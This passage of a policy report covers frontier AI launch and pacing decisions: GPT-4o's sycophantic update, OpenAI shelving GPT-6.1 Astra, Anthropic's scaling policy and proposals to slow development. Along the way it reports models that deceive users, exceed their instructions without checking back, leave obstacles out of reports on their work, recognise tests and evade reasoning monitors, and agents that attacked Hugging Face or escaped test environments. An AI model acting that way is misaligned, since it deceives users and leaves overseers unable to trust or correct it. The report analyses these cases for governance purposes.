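| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model was too eager to please | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI had favourable numbers, but its testers were uneasy. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The testers had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

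OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and could not reverse the effects of any advice people had already followed.

Asking users which version they prefer is a poor way to find this kind of harm. Suppose 10,000 people try an update, most like it slightly better, and one in a thousand is in a state where flattery is dangerous. The test includes about ten vulnerable people, too few to affect the average, and they may well give the flattering replies a thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to a copy of an OpenAI post kept by Longterm Wiki, so the same rate would mean 500,000 vulnerable people.

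In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A benefit assessment would have checked whether people were better off after weeks of use and whether some were worse off even if the average user was happy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but in this case ordinary users were at risk.

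OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits block future launches, even when the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its deception evaluations mainly to track progress. It also proposed letting users opt in to an "alpha" phase and comment before some launches.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back a model and gave deception as one of its reasons. In August 2026, before that decision, it had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and then kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security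 incident in which OpenAI's agents acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

OpenAI slowed down unilaterally. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the slowdown did not keep Astra off the market for long. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, initially only to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, and said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Two smaller models followed later that month.

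OpenAI planned to release an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The upgrade was meant to be especially good at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In such tasks, a person is least likely to notice that a model has exceeded its instructions.

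Several things probably made it easier to stop. OpenAI had run the tests before launch and was willing to act on a bad result, as it had promised in 2025. It also had GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks old, to sell in the meantime. And computing power was scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes how the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. A firm that cannot serve all its customers loses less by postponing a product that would attract more of them.

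OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution. Siddiqui connects its change of tone to employee resignations, former researchers' warnings and disclosures about AI agents escaping their test environments. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious accident could have damaged those plans. The decision was just as useful to the people it protected despite these motives, but the motives may be weaker next time.

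### What holding back cost

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, so customers waited only two and a half to seven weeks longer. During that time, they went without whatever the shelved model would have done better than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI kept releasing other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, which is listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

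How much OpenAI lost by not releasing GPT-6.1 is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe how many customers the model would have won. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes GPT-6.1 as already existing in September and trainable "largely within a week", which suggests that OpenAI did not throw away months of work. The company was still competitive when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The model scored 62 on an index of overall ability compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. It also cost about $4 per task, against $26.54 for Fable. These figures appear in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The article also describes harsh early reviews from developers who found GPT-6.2 unreliable in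 practice.

OpenAI says its earlier pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That is plausible, but the company also used this claim to argue for rules that would bind its rivals.

The benefit of the delay is also uncertain. In the safety report for GPT-6.2, OpenAI said that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

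The relevant comparison for the shelving decision is with GPT-6.1, though, and outsiders had little information to go on. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments from the day after the announcement, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI evidently has a standard that a nearly finished product can fail, but it is less clear how high that standard is or whether it rises as models become more capable.

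### Pressure, error or optimism?

A firm under competitive pressure may know that its tests are too short and accept the risk because it would lose customers by waiting. An optimistic firm thinks that short tests are enough. GPT-4o's launch probably involved some optimism, since many of the employees who objected to the schedule expected the model to pass. Optimism and competitive pressure can also work together, because a deadline is easier to keep when the firm sees the tests as a formality.

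Internal messages from the weeks before the GPT-4o launch would be the best evidence of whether competition influenced it. The case would be strong if they showed that leaders chose May 13 because of Google and refused a request for more time for the same reason, but much weaker if leaders had set the date before they knew Google's. The lawsuits could uncover such messages, since each side can demand documents from the other. The one-day gap alone is suggestive, but Google may have influenced only the exact date, as may have happened with GPT-5.2.

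A longer record would also help. Someone with access to OpenAI's files could compare how long it tested each model with how soon a rival was due to launch. Shorter tests before rivals' launches would suggest competitive pressure, especially if the models were equally risky. Honest errors should sometimes delay a harmless model, so if nearly all of a company's errors are premature releases, some incentive is probably influencing its decisions. That incentive could be revenue rather than competition, since revenue would tempt a monopolist too.

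By these standards, the evidence for competitive pressure is moderate for GPT-4o and weak for the 2025 update. OpenAI's review of the update mentions no deadline or rival and says OpenAI misread the evidence, although a company has reason to prefer that explanation. Competition may still have had an indirect effect, since a firm competing for users has a reason to train its product on what they like.

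OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 while Anthropic and Google were free to release their own models, which counts against the claim that competition always outweighs reasons to hold a model back. But OpenAI already had a strong new product on sale and too little computing power to meet demand. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI holding back a model while it was clearly behind and losing customers.

### Who decided, and who did not

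Users had no formal role in any of these decisions. Leaders set the date for GPT-4o, the preparedness team ran the tests, and employees could only complain. In 2025 a small number of users tried the flattering update, and OpenAI treated their reactions as data. In 2026 the public learned from a newspaper that a model had failed its tests. OpenAI has consulted the public about how its models should behave, but not about whether to launch the ones in this section.

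OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns decisions about the severe risks it covers to insiders. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, another expert who commented on the shelving, was pleased that OpenAI had stopped but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits and thought talk of slowing down was beside the point.

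Giving users a vote would not necessarily have helped. The people who tried the 2025 update liked it, so users might have approved it by a comfortable margin in a simple poll. A panel with time to deliberate might have made a better decision if OpenAI had shown it the expert testers' doubts and let it hear from people who rely on ChatGPT for personal advice.

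## Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge and the 2026 call for a joint slowdown

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 when the model was nearly ready for release. Anthropic had made a more demanding promise, years in advance, to stop if its safety measures fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a company pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down together.

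### The promise and what replaced it

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards lagged behind their abilities. Anthropic (2026) described the approach as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic specified the safeguards for near-term models but left those for later generations largely undefined.

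Anthropic softened the policy before it abandoned the pledge. Under an October 2024 revision, a model able to copy itself and operate independently would trigger further tests rather than stricter safeguards, and the usual interval between full evaluations increased from three months to six. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. But Anthropic kept the basic rule that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

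Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic replaced the rule with a promise to disclose more. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are, what it has done about the dangers, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a very capable model and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

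Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop work if its safeguards were found inadequate, but the new one lets it publish the finding and continue. If its case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the shareholders. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

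### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 keeps some commitments to delay, all of which depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
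| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

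A model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic may be approaching that point. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). However, METR's figure uses a different baseline, so it does not establish whether a model has crossed the threshold.

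The appendix contains no commitment to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. This is the situation most like a race, and the one where competitive pressure is strongest. The commitment to match careful competitors also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows, because all of them must be careful. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it.

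To tell which situation applies, Anthropic also needs to know what its rivals are doing. It admits that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its best judgement. Rivals' unreleased models make that judgement harder. Because the commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence, Anthropic is generally free to continue when it is uncertain about competitors.

### Reasons and answers

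Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, companies have more powerful models. Second, the political climate in Washington had turned against regulation. Third, some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest standard of protection against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

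The company also claimed some successes for the old policy. It had developed better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own rules, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is some evidence that one company's promise can influence others, although companies found it easier to copy the framework than to accept a binding pause.

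Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. But it could also have kept the pledge and paused if the safeguards proved unattainable. It argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, while a careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. By its own account, that situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

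A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put similar reasoning into numbers. In the commenter's example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if anyone else does, which gives Anthropic good reason not to drop out. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of leading, staying in raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if its participation also makes everyone else hurry, and that haste lowers the chance by more than seven percentage points, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race.

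Mowshowitz (2026) makes an objection of this kind in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes its example will start a "race to the top" on safety, but he argues that it also induces others to race to superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The dispute therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up, neither of which anyone has measured well. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three equally dangerous labs, and in that model one lab's restraint reduces the risk. A lone pause by Anthropic could therefore raise the risk only if Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

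### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on what competitors did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

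OpenAI's rules require safeguards, which the company may relax if it has evidence that a rival is behaving badly. Anthropic has no unconditional duty to stop, but it accepts a duty to delay if it has evidence that its rivals are behaving well or have fallen far behind. The difference matters most when a company cannot tell what its competitors are doing, because OpenAI must then keep its original safeguards while Anthropic has no duty to delay.

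OpenAI's clause has a different weakness. A company that promises only to be safer than its least careful rival can lower its standard a long way if that rival's standard is low enough. OpenAI's test of overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI applies the test itself. Neither company lets the public help decide whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker protection.

### The call for a joint slowdown

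In July 2026, AI company employees published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatures by a later count. That September, Amodei echoed its title in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that seemed to reverse Anthropic's course. Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have, without halting training.

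Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he took as a warning about what similar but more capable systems could do.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
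2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, who can make a promise to slow down believable but do not slow anything down themselves. The September essay is therefore less of a reversal than it first appears. In February Anthropic refused to follow the strictest standards alone but said it would press for them across the industry, and in September Amodei called for a joint slowdown.

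Amodei also argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Gans's work on AI adoption also implies that a pause is worthwhile if people use it to learn.

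Amodei also wrote in the essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. His steps have evaluators inspect companies, companies coordinate with one another, and governments negotiate, but none of them sets up a process for public deliberation. A slower pace would help a legislature or citizens' assembly that was already at work, but it would not create one.

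Amodei published the essay on Saturday, September 12, and by that night his rivals Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers compete to buy, had come out against slowing down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the labs' agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

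Neither the American nor the Chinese government took up the proposal that weekend. On Monday President Donald Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later in September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and its accord on superintelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026) still maintained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so China's position matters to any slowdown by American companies.

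### Waiting periods and a late start

That second essay, published on November 30, set out five elements of a possible US law: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under such a law, the government could block the training or use of a model that presented an unacceptable risk.

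Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compared the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wanted to distinguish the routine use of AI in AI research, which companies have practised for years, from a future in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

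Anthropic adopted a shorter delay than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times treats the shorter delay as a sign of the pressure on AI labs, which must balance safety against investors' demands for new models.

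Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. The delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

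Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence. The embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

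Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement. The company had sold shares to the public earlier that month at $83, and the price had dipped below that level the week before the essay. One morning's trading may reflect other news, but it doesn't support the idea that investors would severely punish a short delay.

### How much time would a wait buy?

During a waiting period, a company continues its research with its previous model, so the delay depends on how much better the new one is at research. Suppose developing a successor takes 240 days with the old model's help and 120 days with the new one's. If researchers must use the old model for the first 60 days, they complete a quarter of the work. They finish the rest in 90 days with the new model. The successor arrives after 150 days instead of 120, so the 60-day wait delays it by 30 days.

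More generally, a wait of *w* days delays the successor by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is the factor by which the new model speeds up research. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays the successor by about five days. If it makes research five times as fast, the delay is 48 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and its effect grows as self-improvement becomes more rapid. The delays also accumulate, so four successive models that each doubled the speed of research would add 120 days in total.

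Forecasters have produced estimates of the same order with a more detailed model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day rule would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day rule by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates for earlier milestones:

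| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

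Even so, the estimated four months falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei wanted. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

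The six-week delay shows why people can disagree about the size of a sacrifice. Amodei calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays can lose much of its lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability. That is a reason for a common rule, which could postpone the danger without making one company give up its lead.

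### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed measuring models instead of counting days. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Researchers then test it on unseen text and record the probability *p* it gave to each actual next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

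Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify publishing them. He expects models to gain further transformative abilities and become harder to audit when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated standard, for example by finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

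Progress on this measure has accelerated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Moving from 0.70 to 0.68 would take OpenAI almost 11 months at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the recent one. Companies that waited until they reached the window to agree on a standard would therefore have little time to do so.

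Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The measure does not cover reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods, according to the summary of Kaplan's article in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). They might then advance rapidly once the limit was lifted.

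A limit on loss would not restrict gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Companies would also struggle to compare their figures. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. The first divides the passage into 100 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8. The second divides it into 125, so its loss per token is 0.64. The second would seem much closer to a limit of 0.6, although it is no more capable. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a common sample of text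 that none of them had used in training.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that companies could also game the measure. In their example, a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities warranted, and so could stay within a limit. They still think loss limits would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing, and could be part of a larger system. Lifland prefers capping the computing power companies devote to AI research, which would also slow the search for better training methods.

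### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Anthropic called for a slower pace, it was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei lent some support to such criticism by writing that coordinated pacing would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

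Pacing can protect the leader or help its rivals, depending on its form. A limit on speed tends to preserve the existing order, because a company six months behind has trouble catching up if everyone must advance at the same rate. A limit on capability lets others catch up, because the leader has to stop when it reaches the limit. Loss limits are of this second kind. A waiting period falls between the two, because it restricts only models with significantly greater capabilities and leaves a company further behind free to use the models it has.

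Testing and auditing rules carry a different danger, because a small developer would find the cost harder to bear than Anthropic would and might never reach the frontier. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but lawmakers would have to write that exemption into law. A company can profit from a rule that also makes everyone else safer, so the objection is a better reason to examine who gains from each rule than to reject pacing altogether.

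### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

US antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among AI companies to delay releasing better products could look like a cartel restricting output. Good intentions would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional association's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

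Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies with a broad exemption could also agree on prices or on how to divide up customers.

The law also leaves companies several options. A company may slow down by itself, as Anthropic did in November. Kaplan says labs could adopt Pachocki's proposal individually, which may reduce the legal risk if each decides alone, but a company that does so cannot count on its rivals to follow. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact but much less of one to a statute that binds every company, and companies may lobby for such a statute together.

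### Who chooses the speed?

Another objection is that companies would still set the pace under most of these plans. Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, how long it will wait and when its safeguards are good enough to resume pretraining. Embedded evaluators can report a broken promise but cannot make the company promise more. Amodei can reply that his legislative proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait and let the government block a model. Lifland expects disputes over the use of this blocking power but supports it, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

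In early December 2026 most of the measures bound nobody outside the company that had adopted them.

| Measure | Status | Who can change or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | Anthropic's board can change it after consulting the trust |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, at work at Anthropic | Evaluators can check and report, but not command |
| 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | Anthropic |
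| Six-week delay in pretraining | Voluntary, under way | Anthropic |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposal for a law | An agency, if Congress passes it |
| Limits based on loss | Proposal to developers | The developers who adopt it |

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses those requirements partly in a separate compliance document, so not everything in its scaling policy is legally binding. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

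The public would have a say mainly through legislation, by electing the people who vote on it and by commenting on the rules an agency writes. At present, the public can read Anthropic's reports but cannot vote on the pause pledge, the length of the wait or when pretraining resumes.

Congress could also decide what has to happen before a limit ends. Pachocki's conditions, such as better ways of monitoring models, are technical. A company could meet them all without anyone asking who would benefit from the next generation of AI or whether the public wanted it yet. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, come closer to addressing these questions in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The right limit depends on both engineering and how much control people want to keep.

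A legislature would also have to consider the people a delay would harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown that postponed medical research could cause similar losses for other families. If Congress set only the length of the slowdown, the companies would decide how to use the time, including whether to put more of their computing power into safety research or into developing medicines.

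## US federal policy, state AI laws and public opinion

Any federal law on the pace of AI would have to fit with rules that states have made. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most capable models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since 2025 Republican leaders in Washington have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, largely arguing that a mass of state rules would help China. Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for AI.

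### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate Republicans wanted to pass the bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, which Senate rules allow only for provisions that directly affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition for funding. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that states could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole also put $42 billion in broadband money at risk.

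Cruz relied heavily on competition with China to defend the moratorium. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove it would "give a massive gift to communist China". His committee wrote in a press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, that the provision "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race". Cruz also compared AI with the early internet, arguing that light regulation in the 1990s had helped American companies overtake European ones.

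Much of the resistance came from Cruz's own party. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported "American AI dominance" but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. Government Technology's *U.S. Senate Votes to Strike Moratorium on AI Regulation* reports that a survey by the Institute for Family Studies found that voters opposed the moratorium by three to one. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version. It would have exempted some laws on child safety and artists' voices, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She withdrew her support a day later and offered an amendment to remove the whole provision.

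On July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1 (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*). Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, so even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators had little reason to vote for a measure that was bound to lose. The Senate still overruled the House and left state legislatures free to act.

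### The case for a single rule

Companies have a legitimate complaint about having to follow fifty different sets of state AI rules. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry" for firms with very small budgets. If complying with one state's AI law cost a company $50,000 a year, complying with fifty such laws would cost $2.5 million. That is half the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year, but a trivial amount for Google.

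The calculation assumes that each law requires separate work. If a company that meets the strictest law also meets all the others, the cost falls towards that of complying with one law. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told a conference held by the privacy association IAPP that differing state privacy laws had become "manageable" because they shared concepts. He doubted that AI laws would align as closely, and pointed out that legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months. But most bills never become law, and only three states had passed laws on frontier AI, the kind that worried him most.

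The other argument for a federal rule is about democracy. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on testing that model also affects users in Texas, who can't vote in California. Only about 12% of Americans live in California. A one-page summary from Cruz's committee, quoted by Government Technology, objected to letting one state set AI rules for all the others. This is a good reason for Congress to decide how developers should test frontier models, but a much weaker reason to override a state's law on robocalls or on its own agencies' use of AI.

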